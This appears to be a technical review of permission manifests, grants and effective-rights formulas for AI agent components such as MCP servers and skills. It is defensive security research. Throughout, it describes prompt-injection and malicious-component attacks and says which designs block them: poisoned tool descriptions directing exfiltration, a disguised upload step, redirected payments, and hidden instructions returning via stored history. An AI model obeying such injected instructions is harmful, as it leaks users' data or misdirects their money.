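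Rights can also be divided too finely or in the wrong places. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines 15 permissions for agents at an invented company. Each permission corresponds to a credential that an administrator can issue, such as one for reading Slack messages or one for sending email outside the company. The paper rejects a single "internal search" permission because no single credential would provide it. It also leaves out a right to write to databases because company policy never lets agents do that.

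AgentManifest doesn't always meet this standard. It separates writing files from deleting them, but Bühler and colleagues accept that some enforcement programs may treat the two as one. Their own sandbox can only give a server full access to the camera or none.

### Why a right to run programs can include all the others

An execution right is hard to keep narrow because the program a component runs can do things that the component has no right to do itself. Pandoc, for example, accepts a web address in place of an input file, and it can run small programs called filters that alter a document during conversion. A converter with the right to run Pandoc but no network right could still contact a host through Pandoc, unless the sandbox also confines the programs that the converter starts.

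When Bühler and colleagues described MCP servers in Android's vocabulary, a few servers appeared to need permission to read text messages, use a camera or find a precise location. These servers ran on ordinary computers and controlled a plugged-in phone through a command-line tool called the Android Debug Bridge. The researchers concluded that such a server should request the right to run commands. That right would let it reach the phone's messages, camera and location, though its manifest would list none of them.

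SkillGuard divides execution rights further at run time. After it allows a shell command, a second AI agent with read-only access examines the command and any scripts it refers to, and infers which narrower rights they need. SkillGuard then checks each right against the policy, and blocks the command if the analysis fails. This would catch a script that openly uploads a file, but it depends on a model reading the script correctly. A script that hides an address, as the Maps server does, would be harder to judge.

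### Do the vocabularies cover what components do?

Under default-deny, if no entry in the vocabulary describes what a component needs, its developer must either leave the request out, so that the component fails, or ask for something broader. Both groups of researchers checked their lists against real components.

Bühler and colleagues took the 300 MCP servers with the most GitHub stars on PulseMCP, a directory of servers, and managed to download 296. A language model then wrote a manifest for each one. The most common entries were:

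| Capability | Share of 296 servers |
|---|---|
| Make outgoing network connections | 83.1% |
| Read environment variables | 79.6% |
| Read files | 74.1% |
| Write files | 49.3% |
| Accept incoming connections | 30.6% |

These five capabilities alone average about three per server. Four in five servers read environment variables, and a general right to do so would expose any keys stored there. Only a small minority of servers needed to run commands, whereas half of the skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample showed signs of being able to run shell commands. One likely reason is that an MCP server comes with its own code for the job, while many skills rely on the agent's shell.

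The table is little help in judging whether the vocabulary is complete, because the generator rejected any entry outside the list. To look for gaps, the researchers ran the generator again with Android's full set of permissions. The only apparent gaps in AgentManifest were phone permissions, which turned out to be false alarms. But they built AgentManifest from Android's permissions, so both lists could easily share a gap.

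Pan and colleagues avoided that problem by having people record actions before matching them to the vocabulary. They collected 1,260 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP. For each of its 63 categories, they took the ten skills with the most stars and ten others at random. Two researchers independently read every skill and marked each explicit instruction to the agent to act on a resource. They found such instructions in 784 skills and excluded the rest. Those 784 skills mentioned objects 1,408 times, and 1,407 of these mentions matched an object in the vocabulary, which gives the published coverage of 99.93%. The researchers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they often differed over what a passage involved and settled it by discussion.

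Files made up 25.9% of the mentions and source code 17.4%. Four of the 21 objects never appeared: cameras, microphones, shell profiles and the permission policy. Loading content into the agent's context, the kind of right that most distinguishes SkillGuard, came up only twice. That count probably understates its importance, because loading any skill puts its instructions into the context, even if the skill's text doesn't mention this.

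High coverage also doesn't show that the entries are useful, since a vocabulary with the single entry "anything" would cover every mention. It shows that authors can name what their skills do, but the email skill's author also chose the right names, and the rights they described still allowed the attack. The study also counted only what the skills state openly, so it could have missed rights that a hidden instruction would need.

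### Writing manifests automatically

Few existing components have a manifest that lists their rights, and many developers would not write one unprompted. Bühler and colleagues therefore built a generator that drafts manifests for developers to correct. A small language model (GPT-5 mini) reads a server's code and documentation five times, each time listing the capabilities it finds and a reason for each. A larger model (GPT-5) with access to the code then combines the five drafts. Generating manifests for all 296 servers in both vocabularies cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest.

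To test the generated manifests, the researchers posted them on the GitHub pages of the top 96 servers and asked the maintainers to check them. Their percentages correspond to 17 manifests accepted, 4 rejected, 4 still under discussion and 71 requests unanswered. The reported accuracy of 80.9% matches 17 of the 21 manifests that got a clear verdict, so one different verdict would shift it by almost five points. The maintainers saw only the general capabilities, not the specific folders or hosts, so they judged the easier part of the problem.

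The researchers also compared 48 of the generated manifests with ones they wrote by hand. They counted 17 capabilities for each server, one fewer than in their published list, perhaps because they merged two entries. The generated manifests matched the handwritten ones on 787 of the resulting 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.5%. Most of those decisions are easy, since the average server needs only a few capabilities. If these 48 servers resemble the full set, an empty manifest would have matched roughly 80% of the time. The generator got every capability right in 28 of the 48 manifests.

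The human-written manifests are also an imperfect standard. Two researchers each wrote 24 of them in eight hours, about 20 minutes per server, and nobody wrote a second version of any manifest for comparison.

Of the 29 mismatches, 23 were capabilities that the generator left out and 6 were ones it wrongly added. Those counts should make its precision (the share of listed capabilities that are right) higher than its recall (the share of needed capabilities that it lists). The researchers report a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96, so the counts or the rates may contain an error, or the researchers may have averaged the rates in some other way. If the counts are right, the generator's usual mistake is the safer one under default-deny, because a missing right makes the component fail visibly.

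The omissions also cast doubt on the maintainers' replies. The manual comparison found 23 omissions in the 48 servers, which were among the 96 whose maintainers the researchers had asked. No maintainer had reported a missing capability, and the researchers took this to mean that the generator had missed none. Maintainers who glance at a short list may notice an entry that doesn't belong more easily than a missing one.

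A generated manifest describes what the code does, whether or not the code should do it. For a converter that secretly uploads files, the generator might well list outgoing network access and give a plausible reason. The entry would help only if the reader noticed that a converter doesn't need network access.

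## Why is a manifest a request and not a grant?

A component's author writes its manifest or approves a generated draft. If the supervisor gives the component every right the manifest lists, then the author, whom the user knows nothing about, has decided what the component may do. A grant therefore has to come from someone else, and the system has to record it where the component can't edit it.

Suppose the converter in the documentation pipeline has a dishonest author, who adds a line to the manifest requesting outgoing network access. A supervisor that treats the manifest as a grant will allow the connection. The supervisor still nominally follows default-deny, because it refuses everything the manifest leaves out, but the attacker chooses the exceptions.

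If every request were granted, even honest authors' manifests would probably grow. An author who forgets a right gets a broken component and complaints from users, whereas an author who requests too many notices no difference. MixerBox, whose 17 ChatGPT plugins shared one manifest, had little reason to write a separate one for each.

### Requests, grants and approvals

SharedOS is an early-stage permission layer for agents. According to its *Permission model* documentation, a request for a right has no effect until an eligible issuer turns it into a grant. The grant records who receives the right, who issued it, what it covers and when it expires. SharedOS loads grants from a store that the host controls or verifies them independently, so a caller cannot gain a right by attaching a grant to its own message. If the store is unavailable, SharedOS refuses the operation.

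SharedOS also has its trusted core, rather than a manifest's author, write the request. When an operation matches no grant, the core describes the right that would have allowed it. The host can pass this description to the resource's owner, and any new grant takes effect from the agent's next turn. The core accepts no such descriptions from outside, so a reviewer sees what an attempted operation needed, which a manifest's author can only predict.

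A user's approval is distinct from both a manifest and a grant. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) describes HCP, an experimental runtime that checks an agent's tool calls just before they execute. In one example, a user has permission to read a calendar note, and an outside description directs the agent to forward a secret to an attacker. HCP refuses even if the user accepts a confirmation dialog, because the calendar grant doesn't cover the outside destination. For some actions, HCP requires approval as well as a grant, but approval can't replace a missing grant.

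### What a manifest is still good for

A manifest can set an upper limit on what anybody may request later. In *AgentBound*, the enforcement program aborts the run if the agent tries to add a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, such as access to environment variables for a server that never declared it. This helps against prompt injection, because if a hidden sentence on a web page leads the agent to seek network access for an honest converter, the attempt fails without showing the user a dialog they might accept by habit. A dishonest author can set the limit higher, so it mainly protects against the misuse of honest components.

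SkillGuard (Pan et al.) is less clear about undeclared actions. In its account of access control, the user decides whether to allow them, but in its account of enforcement, the system blocks them. If the user can approve an undeclared action, the manifest only determines when a prompt appears.

People can also review a manifest before installation. In the AgentBound study, one maintainer asked to check a generated manifest pointed out that the server only called web services and did not need the right to read files. Someone who knows what a component is for can quickly spot an unneeded right like this. Other maintainers suggested marking rights as required or optional, which would let a user refuse the optional ones and still run the component.

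Finally, a manifest makes some misbehaviour detectable. Pan and colleagues describe an attack on a skill for editing Word documents, in which the attacker adds what looks like a routine backup step but uploads the document to the attacker's server. SkillGuard inspects the backup script and blocks it because it needs permission to post data to the web, which the manifest doesn't list. Another attack on the same kind of skill tells the agent to replace politically sensitive words in the document. SkillGuard can't stop this attack because ordinary editing also reads and writes files.

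### AgentBound's two steps

The AgentBound paper illustrates its design with an agent that documents a code repository using two MCP servers, one for files and one for fetching web pages. In the first step, each server's author lists general capabilities in a manifest. The file server's manifest lists reading and writing files, and the fetch server's lists outgoing connections. Neither manifest specifies a folder or an address.

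In the second step, when the agent first runs, it must turn each general capability into a runtime permission with a definite target, and the user must consent. For files, this means a folder or file and an access mode. For the network, it means an exact web address. In the example, the user allows the file server to read the codebase and write only the README file, and specifies the address where the fetch server may look for further documentation. The enforcement program then starts the servers with only those permissions.

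In the paper's next hypothetical example, an attacker changes one server's tool description to instruct the agent to overwrite each file after reading it and send the contents to an outside address. The manifests alone would permit both actions, since they list file writing and network access. The runtime permissions stop the agent from overwriting the code or connecting to the attacker's address. The README is still writable, so the attack could presumably erase it.

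For the documentation pipeline, the two steps would look like this:

| Component | General capability in the manifest | What the user names |
|---|---|---|
| Fetcher | Outgoing connections | The documentation site |
| Converter | Read files | The project folder, read-only |
| Converter | Run commands | Nothing, as AgentBound describes no narrowing by program |
| Publisher | Read files | The finished document |
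| Publisher | Read environment variables | The upload key |
| Publisher | Outgoing connections | The team's public site |

If the dishonest converter also requested outgoing connections, the user would have to name a host, though the converter's job involves none. A user might say yes to a yes-or-no question without thinking, but supplying an address takes more thought.

That advantage shrinks if the manifest supplies the address. When a server always contacts the same address, its author can list that address in the manifest as a fixed permission, which the agent's developer can import at run time. But the converter's author could list an address too. If the agent's developer imports it without checking it, the converter's author has in effect granted the right and chosen its target. It would be safer to show imported addresses to the user in the same dialog as the others.

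### What a false declaration gains in other designs

In ordinary use, SkillGuard sends requests for dangerous permissions to the user, who can allow the action once, allow it for the session or deny it. Approval for a session keeps the limits in the manifest entry. For their evaluation, however, Pan and colleagues replaced the user with a rule that approves everything the manifest declares.

Two of the researchers also wrote the manifests, by reading and sometimes running the safe versions of the skills. They then used these manifests to test versions that contained attacks, so every manifest accurately described what the safe version needed. Pan and colleagues call their result a lower bound on SkillGuard's protection, because a real user might refuse some of the requests. This is reasonable if the attacker can alter a skill's instructions but not its manifest. However, an attacker who publishes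 a skill writes both. The author of the fake backup step could declare the right to post data, and the evaluation's rule would approve it. Protection against such an attacker could fall below the reported lower bound.

A real user would at least get a prompt in that case, since posting data is a dangerous permission. SkillGuard allows normal permissions, such as fetching a web page and reading source code, without a prompt if the manifest declares them and the action meets any stated limits. A skill that declares both could read private code and send it to a site's owner by adding it to the end of a web address that it fetches. Unless the operator's default policy forbids one of the two actions, the author's declaration is enough to permit both.

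HCP relies on adapter authors instead. Adapters are pieces of code that connect HCP to services and run inside the runtime's own process. Each adapter declares the access it needs and the effects it has, and determines which resource a call will touch. Liu assumes that adapters do all of this accurately. HCP ignores claims in tool descriptions and checks each call against the grants, but the check uses the resource that the adapter reports.

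Suppose the converter were an HCP adapter that reported the project folder and then opened the user's key file. The check would pass because a grant covers the reported folder. Since the adapter runs in the same process as the runtime, as a native OpenClaw plugin does in the gateway, it could also call the runtime's internal functions or alter its shared data. Liu acknowledges this limit, does not test malicious adapters, and objects to calling adapters "partially trusted" because the phrase would hide how much depends on them.

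A false manifest in AgentBound normally leads only to a dialog that the user may refuse, but a false report in HCP can defeat the check itself because the check relies on what the code reports about itself. HCP therefore suits adapters that the operator wrote or reviewed. Third-party code would need a barrier that doesn't depend on the code's own report.

### Signed claims and the authority to make them

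A signature on a manifest shows who signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true, because a dishonest author can sign a false manifest. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) addresses part of this problem by limiting what each signer may vouch for. The design is part of Enclawed, an agent gateway from Metere's company.

Metere wanted an agent to use Google's MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. A host normally learns which tools a server offers from the server itself. The server's encryption certificate proves only that the host reached the address it asked for, and an attacker can get a valid certificate for their own address.

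In Metere's design, a server publishes a short signed file at a fixed web address. The file contains the server's identity and a clearance, which is the level of sensitive data it claims to be fit to handle. The default scale runs from "public" through "internal", "confidential" and "restricted" to two higher levels. The host keeps its own list of signers, with each signer's public key and the levels that the signer may vouch for. It then checks the file in this order:

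1. The file is readable and describes an MCP server.
2. It contains a signature and identifies the signer's key.
3. The key is on the host's list and has not expired.
4. The host's list lets that signer vouch for the claimed level.
5. The signature matches the file's contents.
6. The claimed level is at least the level that the host requires.
7. If the file lists particular web hosts, the server is on one of them.

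Suppose the publisher runs as a remote server and claims the "restricted" level to receive unreleased documentation. A community signer has signed the claim, but the host trusts that signer only up to "internal", so it refuses the server even though the signature is genuine. If the server's operator obtains a signature for "internal" and then edits the file to read "restricted", the signature no longer matches the file. Metere writes that "A server cannot self-promote" and includes both cases in the test set for other implementations. The strict version of Enclawed also locks the list of signers after startup, so a misled agent can't add one.

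Admitting a server to the host doesn't authorise its tools. The operator keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server, whatever the server advertises. For Gmail, the list includes tools for listing labels, searching messages and creating drafts. If the agent requests a tool that deletes everything, the host refuses before it sends anything over the network.

The signed claim has had little use outside Enclawed so far. Metere acknowledges that public MCP servers don't publish signed claims yet. Google publishes none, so Enclawed's bundled connector for Google's servers skips the signature checks on the server. Enclawed relies instead on its own signed manifest for the connector and on the closed tool list. In the open version of Enclawed, a failed check produces a warning and the host may continue.

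Even in the strict version, a valid claim means only that someone the operator trusts has vouched for the server, and the host cannot tell how carefully that person checked it. Metere also states that an admitted server can still misbehave within its permitted tools.

### What changed on Android

Android's permission system, which AgentBound and SkillGuard both drew on, once tied the user's decision much more closely to the manifest. According to the Android Open Source Project, users of Android 5.1 and earlier granted an app's dangerous permissions, which expose private data or give control over the device, when they installed or updated it. The user made a single decision about the author's whole list.

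Android 6.0 moved permission decisions from install time to run time. Lake (2015) announced in *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions* that users would no longer have to accept a list of permissions before installing an app. An app could instead ask for a permission when the user reached the feature that needed it, and users could later withdraw permissions in the system settings.

Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions* requires apps to ask for dangerous permissions at run time even if the manifest declares them. Microsoft's *Activity.RequestPermissions Method*, a reference page for the same Android function, adds that an app may ask only for permissions its manifest lists. For dangerous permissions, the manifest is therefore an upper limit, as it is in AgentBound. Since Android 10, a few permissions, including those for text messages and call logs, have also required approval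 from the installer, such as the app store, and the user can't override the installer's decision.

For other permissions, a manifest entry is still enough. Android grants "normal" permissions, including general internet access, automatically at installation. CommonsWare's *Requesting Permissions* confirms that an app needs only the manifest entry for these. An Android-style rule would therefore give the dishonest converter network access simply because its manifest listed it. Network access may be low-risk for an app that can read little private data, but a component that reads a whole project folder could use it to leak the contents.

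Android also grants permissions to whole apps, whereas an agent's components are more like the libraries inside an app. According to Android Developers, when a library needs a permission, the user sees the request as coming from the app. Some libraries add their own entries to the app's manifest. If an agent system worked the same way, the user would see a request from the agent and couldn't tell whether the fetcher or the converter needed the permission. A component-level model has to identify the component in each request and record each grant separately.

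### Can an attacker's own code write the manifest?

Generating manifests automatically seems to bring back the problem of self-authorisation, because a manifest that AgentBound's generator drafts from malicious code will list whatever the attack needs. The generator also reads the server's documentation, which the code's author also wrote and could use to mislead it.

The objection is correct about what the generator would produce, but nobody has tested how much harm this does in AgentBound. Its security tests used some handwritten manifests and some generated ones that had been checked by hand. For four servers from a public collection of malicious servers, the tests used manifests generated from the harmless originals.

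One of the four was the Google Maps server that secretly contacts another machine. A manifest generated from the malicious version would probably have contained the same general entry as the harmless version's manifest, because both versions need outgoing connections. In the test, a runtime permission that covered only Google's address blocked the attack. If the generator had found the hidden address and added it as a fixed permission, the user could have seen an unexplained numeric address next to Google's and refused it.

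The damage depends on whether the attack needs more than the component's legitimate job:

| Attack | What the generated manifest would probably add | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A converter uploads the files it reads | Network access | A reviewer who knows that a converter needs no network, or a user who has no host to name |
| A maps server contacts a different machine | Nothing, or one extra address | A grant that covers only the proper address |
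| A time server's description tells the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments that it makes through another tool | Nothing | Neither the manifest nor the grant |

AgentBound failed to block the payment attack in the researchers' tests, even with a manifest based on the harmless server, so generating the manifest from the malicious code would have made no difference. For the converter, a generated manifest could even help if the reviewer had something to compare it with, such as a second manifest written from the component's stated purpose alone. Network access would appear only in the manifest generated from the code, and the reviewer could ask the author why the converter needs it.

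## How does a supervisor work out which rights take effect?

Several parties limit what a component may do, and the supervisor has to turn their limits into one answer. The component's manifest requests rights. The operator, who runs the agent system, sets a policy that covers every component in it. The user grants rights for a particular job. The caller, meaning the agent or component that starts this one, has rights of its own, and they count as a limit too. Under default-deny, the supervisor keeps only the rights that all four allow and then takes away anything the operator or the user has expressly forbidden. What remains is the component's effective rights:

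E = (R ∩ O ∩ U ∩ C) − D

Here R is the request, O the operator's policy, U the user's grant, C the caller's rights and D the explicit denials. The symbol ∩ means intersection, which keeps only what both sides contain. The *AgentBound* framework uses two of these terms, since its sandbox lets an MCP server reach only what both the manifest and the user allow.

The caller's term, C, is easy to forget, but without it a component could have more rights than the agent that started it. Suppose the team lets an agent in a public chat channel read only published pages, but the agent can start the publisher. Without C, any visitor could publish a page through the publisher. *Secure Abstraction with Code Capabilities* (2012) solved a similar problem for services on a network. The owner of a service delegates rights to a second party, who can delegate to a third, and each link in the chain carries a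 small function that accepts or rejects a request. The service acts only if every function accepts, so each party can add restrictions but can't remove earlier ones. The functions can be very specific, such as one that lets a client write a number to a file only if it is one higher than the number already there.

Products don't always combine rights this way. Pandey and colleagues note that the Agent Skills standard defines the tools in a skill's `allowed-tools` field as pre-approved, and that at least one major agent uses the field only to skip confirmation prompts. The skill's author therefore adds rights to those the user granted. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agents that use skills, recommends that the host decide whether to allow each action when it is attempted, treating the skill's declarations as one input alongside the rules for the user, the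 workspace and the resource. Skill authors and operators then have to coordinate their changes, because a skill may need rights that the policy no longer gives.

### What the formula guarantees

An action is in the intersection only if it is in every party's set, so the converter can never do something that the operator's policy excludes, whatever its manifest requests or the user approves. Adding another party, such as a company's security team, can only remove rights or leave them unchanged. The order in which the sets are combined makes no difference, so the supervisor can combine the operator's and the user's limits once and apply the caller's limit each time something starts the component. Limits on a right combine in the same way. If one party allows read-only access and another allows read-write access, the component gets read-only access, and a right expires at the earliest time that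 any party has set.

A supervisor that intersects only the policies it can read could give a component more rights when a policy file is missing. If it found no files, it could grant unlimited rights, because the intersection of no sets is by convention everything. To fail closed, the supervisor has to treat a missing, expired or unreadable limit as an empty set, which makes the whole intersection empty. A party with no objection therefore has to record that, for example in an entry that accepts whatever the operator allows. If the supervisor can't read the list of denials, it has to refuse everything, because treating the list as empty would take no rights away.

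*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proves a related guarantee for agents that change over time and delegate rights to one another. A monitor admits an action only if the grant is still valid and covers everything the action requires. Every protected action then falls within a ceiling on rights that the user issued, provided the monitor checks all such actions, all active and delegated rights lie within a ceiling, and the agent can't control the monitor. The guarantee covers each action separately. If the user has issued one ceiling for reading private files and another for publishing, an agent can leak a file by reading it under the first and publishing it under the second.

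### Denials

A default-deny system doesn't strictly need explicit denials, because it already refuses any right that isn't granted, but they make it easier to write exceptions to a broad grant. For example, an operator who lets the converter read a documentation folder may want to exclude files named `.env`, where developers often keep keys, without listing all the other files.

Under deny precedence, a denial overrides every permission, however specific the permission is and whoever granted it. An operator can therefore tell what a denial does without reading all the other rules, which would be impossible if the most specific or the newest rule won. But deny precedence is rigid. If one component has a good reason to read a denied `.env` file, the operator has to rewrite the denial, because no grant can override it.

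The supervisor can subtract denials before, during or after the intersection and get the same result. But it has to apply the denials again whenever it adds a right, such as one a user approves halfway through a job. Otherwise, the addition may restore a right that the operator had forbidden.

The order of the supervisor's steps matters when an operator forbids a combination of rights, such as reading confidential files and sending mail outside the company. Suppose a manifest requests both rights and the user grants only reading. If the supervisor first intersects the request with the grant, only reading remains, so the forbidden pair never arises and the component works. If the supervisor instead breaks up the pair first and drops reading, the component gets neither right.

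*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) reports a problem of this kind. It tested a method that checked the full set of permissions before a task began and removed one permission from each forbidden pair, which could take away a right the task needed. The method worked properly when a classifier had already narrowed the set to the task. The paper therefore recommends fixing the role's ceiling and the classifier's selection in advance, but applying the forbidden pairs while the agent works. It did not test that arrangement, which would need software to track the order in which the agent uses its permissions.

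### Why targets have to be intersected too

A supervisor that compared only the names of rights would give the converter too much access. The manifest, the operator and the user might all list "read files", and the intersection would then be a right to read files with no limit on which folders.

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits where an agent's data may go. It defines a right as an operation together with a scope, such as a folder or the beginning of a web address. One right lies within another only if the operations are the same and its scope lies inside the other's. When the researchers replayed 163 recorded runs with the detailed scopes removed from the system, the share of attacks it blocked fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

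The intersection of two folders is the inner folder if one contains the other, and otherwise nothing. The supervisor has to compare paths folder by folder. `project/docs-private` begins with the same characters as `project/docs`, so a supervisor that compared only the opening characters would let the converter into both. Two dots in a path mean "go up one level", so `project/docs/public/../internal` starts in the public subfolder and ends outside it.

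Links cause a similar problem. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location. If `project/docs/public/archive` is a link to `project/internal`, its path is inside the public subfolder but the files it opens are not. The supervisor has to check the real location at the moment of access, because somebody can change the link after an earlier check. A hard link is worse because it gives the same file a second ordinary name, and neither path reveals the other. The operator therefore has to control who can add files to the allowed folder.

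A mismatch between two names for the same folder does more damage in a denial than in a permission. On many computers, `Secrets` and `secrets` are the same folder. If the supervisor treats them as different, a component with permission for `secrets` stops with an error when it tries to open `Secrets`, but a component denied `secrets` can read the files by asking for `Secrets`.

Host names put the most general part at the end. If the operator allows `*.example.org` and the user allows `docs.example.org`, the intersection is `docs.example.org`. A supervisor that looked for "example.org" anywhere in the name would also accept `example.org.attacker.net`, which the owner of `attacker.net` controls. A permitted site can also redirect a request to another host, so the supervisor has to check the new host as well. Matching programs by name alone is also unsafe, because a project folder could contain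 a different program called `pandoc`.

The overlap between two patterns is sometimes hard to write as a single pattern. For example, `docs.*` and `*.example.org` both match `docs.example.org` and `docs.eu.example.org`, but `docs.*.example.org` would miss the first name. Instead of merging such patterns, the supervisor can keep each party's list and check every attempted action against all of them, which gives the same answer.

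### Rights at online services

Online services usually express rights as OAuth scopes, whose names don't reliably show what they cover. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) compares scopes by the operations that Google and Microsoft publish for each one. Google's advertising service AdSense has a full scope, `adsense`, and a read-only one, `adsense.readonly`. If the operator allows the full scope and a component requests the read-only one, a supervisor that compares names finds no match and refuses the request, although the policy permits it.

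Comparing operations correctly identifies which rights should take effect, but the service may have no scope that grants exactly those rights. Reading a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, requires one of two scopes. `bigquery` covers 286 operations in 10 services, including some that change data. `cloud-platform.read-only` covers 565 operations in 27 services. Neither scope contains the other, and Xu found no smaller grant that allows the read.

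Suppose the manifest requests one of these scopes and the operator allows the other. Both scopes include the operation the task needs, so the component should be able to proceed. But Google can't issue a credential that covers only the shared operations and is still sufficient for the task, because it would be narrower than both scopes, and both are already minimal. The supervisor would have to hold a broader credential itself and forward only the permitted calls.

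Xu found more than one such minimal grant for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365, and for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's resources. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the published tables, so the figures don't measure how often working agents encounter this problem.

Permissions with the same privilege level can reach very different numbers of endpoints (addresses that each accept a kind of request). Microsoft assigns almost every Graph permission a level from 1 to 4. To list and create certain permission grants, an application can use a permission that reaches 355 endpoints or one that reaches 11, and both have level 4. It would be simpler for a supervisor to take the lowest level that any party allows, but it would then treat these two permissions as equal.

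### The converter, line by line

Suppose the converter's manifest requests access to all the project's files, Pandoc and any host. The operator allows the documentation folder, Pandoc and one host that offers document templates, but denies all files named `.env`. The user allows only the public subfolder and no network, and accepts the operator's choice of program. The agent that starts the converter can read the whole project, run Pandoc and Git, and contact the template host.

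| Step | Read files | Run programs | Contact hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest requests | `project/` | Pandoc | Any |
| Operator allows | `project/docs/` | Pandoc | `templates.example.org` |
| *Left so far* | `project/docs/` | Pandoc | `templates.example.org` |
| User allows | `project/docs/public/` | Whatever the operator allows | None |
| *Left so far* | `project/docs/public/` | Pandoc | None |
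| Caller holds | `project/` | Pandoc, Git | `templates.example.org` |
| *Left so far* | `project/docs/public/` | Pandoc | None |
| Denied | Files named `.env` | None | None |
| **Effective rights** | `project/docs/public/`, except `.env` files | Pandoc | None |

If the user had left out the entry for programs, the supervisor would have to treat the missing entry as an empty set, and the converter would start without access to the one program it needs. A grant form therefore needs a way to leave a decision to somebody else.

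These are the outcomes when the converter, or an agent following its instructions, attempts particular actions:

| Attempted action | Outcome | Limits that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Read `project/docs/public/guide.md` | Allowed | None |
| Read `project/docs/roadmap.md` | Refused | User |
| Read `project/src/main.py` | Refused | Operator and user |
| Read `project/docs/public/.env` | Refused | Denial |
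| Run Pandoc | Allowed | None |
| Run Git | Refused | Manifest, operator and user |
| Contact `templates.example.org` | Refused | User |
| Contact any other host | Refused | Operator, user and caller |

Requesting access to any host gained the converter's author nothing, because an honest manifest that asked only for the public subfolder and Pandoc would have produced the same effective rights. But the formula protects only where the operator, user or caller sets a real limit. If the operator had allowed any host, and the user and the caller had both accepted whatever the operator allowed, the converter could have contacted any host its manifest requested.

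A converter that needs the template host will now fail, and its error message may not explain why. The supervisor can show the user which party excluded the host, and the user may want to reconsider.

### Several components in one context

The formula so far covers one component at a time. An agent that loads several skills puts all their instructions into one context, and text that arrives through one skill can lead the agent to use rights granted for another. Some systems respond by allowing only the rights that all the loaded components have in common.

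Intersecting rights across the operator and the user has a different justification from intersecting them across components. The operator and the user are entitled to decide, so a right that either of them withholds should be removed. Intersecting across components is a precaution against their influence on one another. If the converter's manifest omits network access, the publisher loses it too, even though nobody objected to the publisher having it.

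SIGIL, a system by Shen and colleagues, uses both ideas. It loads skills from a protected registry, and each skill's manifest lists the tools it uses, the data it needs and bounds on its behaviour. For a single skill, SIGIL's loader checks whether the listed tools and data are subsets of those the user has authorised. If the manifest lists anything more, the loader asks the user for additional authorisation or stops. SIGIL would therefore not silently reduce the converter's request for the whole project to the public subfolder. The user would learn that the skill requests more than they have authorised, but would also be asked to widen the grant.

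When a job needs several skills, the loader computes the set of tools common to all of them, and does the same for data:

T<sub>common</sub> = T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ … ∩ Tₙ

The behaviour bounds of all the skills apply at once. The agent may use the common set by default if it also lies within the user's scope. The remaining rights, which at least one skill lists but not all of them, require the user's explicit approval:

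T<sub>ask</sub> = (T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ) − T<sub>common</sub>

The sign ∪ stands for union, which is everything that appears in any of the sets. As skills are added, the common set never grows and the set that requires approval never shrinks. The formula marks the tool as needing approval but does not tie the approval to a skill. So once the user has approved the publisher's upload tool, the formula itself does not stop text from the fetcher's web page from leading the agent to use it.

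Shen and colleagues tested this check on 33 malicious skills. The attacks included imitating a legitimate skill's name, injecting instructions that redirect later tool calls, and combining the permissions of several skills. They report that SIGIL mitigated 90.2% of the attacks, and that the one missed case stayed within the rights that the skills shared and the user had authorised. These figures are inconsistent, because one miss in 33 would give 97.0%, and no whole number of skills out of 33 gives 90.2%. The percentage may count something else, such as repeated runs. Shen and colleagues claim only that SIGIL limits permissions in these attacks, not that it stops skills from working together through the text they share, their outputs or their names.

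### An envelope written for the model

After the check, SIGIL's loader puts the skill's text into the model's context along with the common set, which Shen and colleagues call a permission envelope. The loader runs outside the model, so the model can't skip the comparison of manifests. But Shen and colleagues don't describe a later step in which a program outside the model compares each tool call with the envelope.

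In SIGIL's threat model, the language model is an untrusted follower of instructions that may obey a poisoned description once it enters the context. If such a description can make the model upload a file, it can presumably also make it ignore a list of permitted tools. Shen and colleagues present SIGIL as a complement to systems that restrict agents while they run, including Progent, which checks tool calls against a programmable policy. To enforce the envelope on the agent, an operator would need to pass it to a system of that kind.

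### When the common set is too small

Two skills that edit text files may share most of their rights. The three documentation components share none, because the fetcher needs no file access and the converter needs no network access. Under SIGIL's formula, every useful action would therefore require the user's approval.

ChainCaps has a similar problem because it intersects the rights attached to data. Each piece of data has a budget, the set of places it may still go. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only where all of their budgets and the tool's own limit allow. For example, suppose an agent may only display salary figures but may send public news anywhere. If it summarises the two together, it may display the summary but not send it.

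ChainCaps can't determine which words in the context influenced a later output, so it also keeps one budget for the whole context and narrows it with everything the agent reads. Once the agent reads a confidential file, everything it writes afterwards inherits the file's restrictions. In the replayed runs, the share of attacks blocked fell by 7 percentage points without this tracking and by 17 without the intersection rule.

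ChainCaps wrongly interfered in 45% of difficult but harmless tasks. Resetting the context budget at the start of each task reduced this to 20%. For individual exceptions, ChainCaps accepts a signed token that works once, for one request and one chain of data.

A fresh budget is safe only if the old text is removed too. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) demonstrated an attack in which a hidden instruction from a GitHub issue returned to the agent's context through its stored conversation history. The agent had permission to read the history and to send Slack messages, but the user had never authorised sending the retrieved information to the recipient named in the instruction. Resetting the budget between the two steps would have erased the record of where the text came from.

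Repeated intersection also cannot correct a budget that was wrong from the start. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) studied errors in ChainCaps manifests by reading each confidential source and passing its contents through up to two more tools towards an outside destination. If a manifest wrongly lets confidential data leave, the later tools remove that permission only if one of their own limits excludes it.

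Operators can often avoid the problem by running the components as separate stages, each with its own context and effective rights.

### How SkillGuard adds rights together

Pan and colleagues' SkillGuard combines rights in nearly the opposite way. Each session has one record of permissions, which starts with entries from the workspace's default policy. Each skill's manifest adds entries when the agent loads the skill, and the user's approvals for the session add more. SkillGuard allows an action if the record has an eligible entry for that kind of action and the entry's constraints match.

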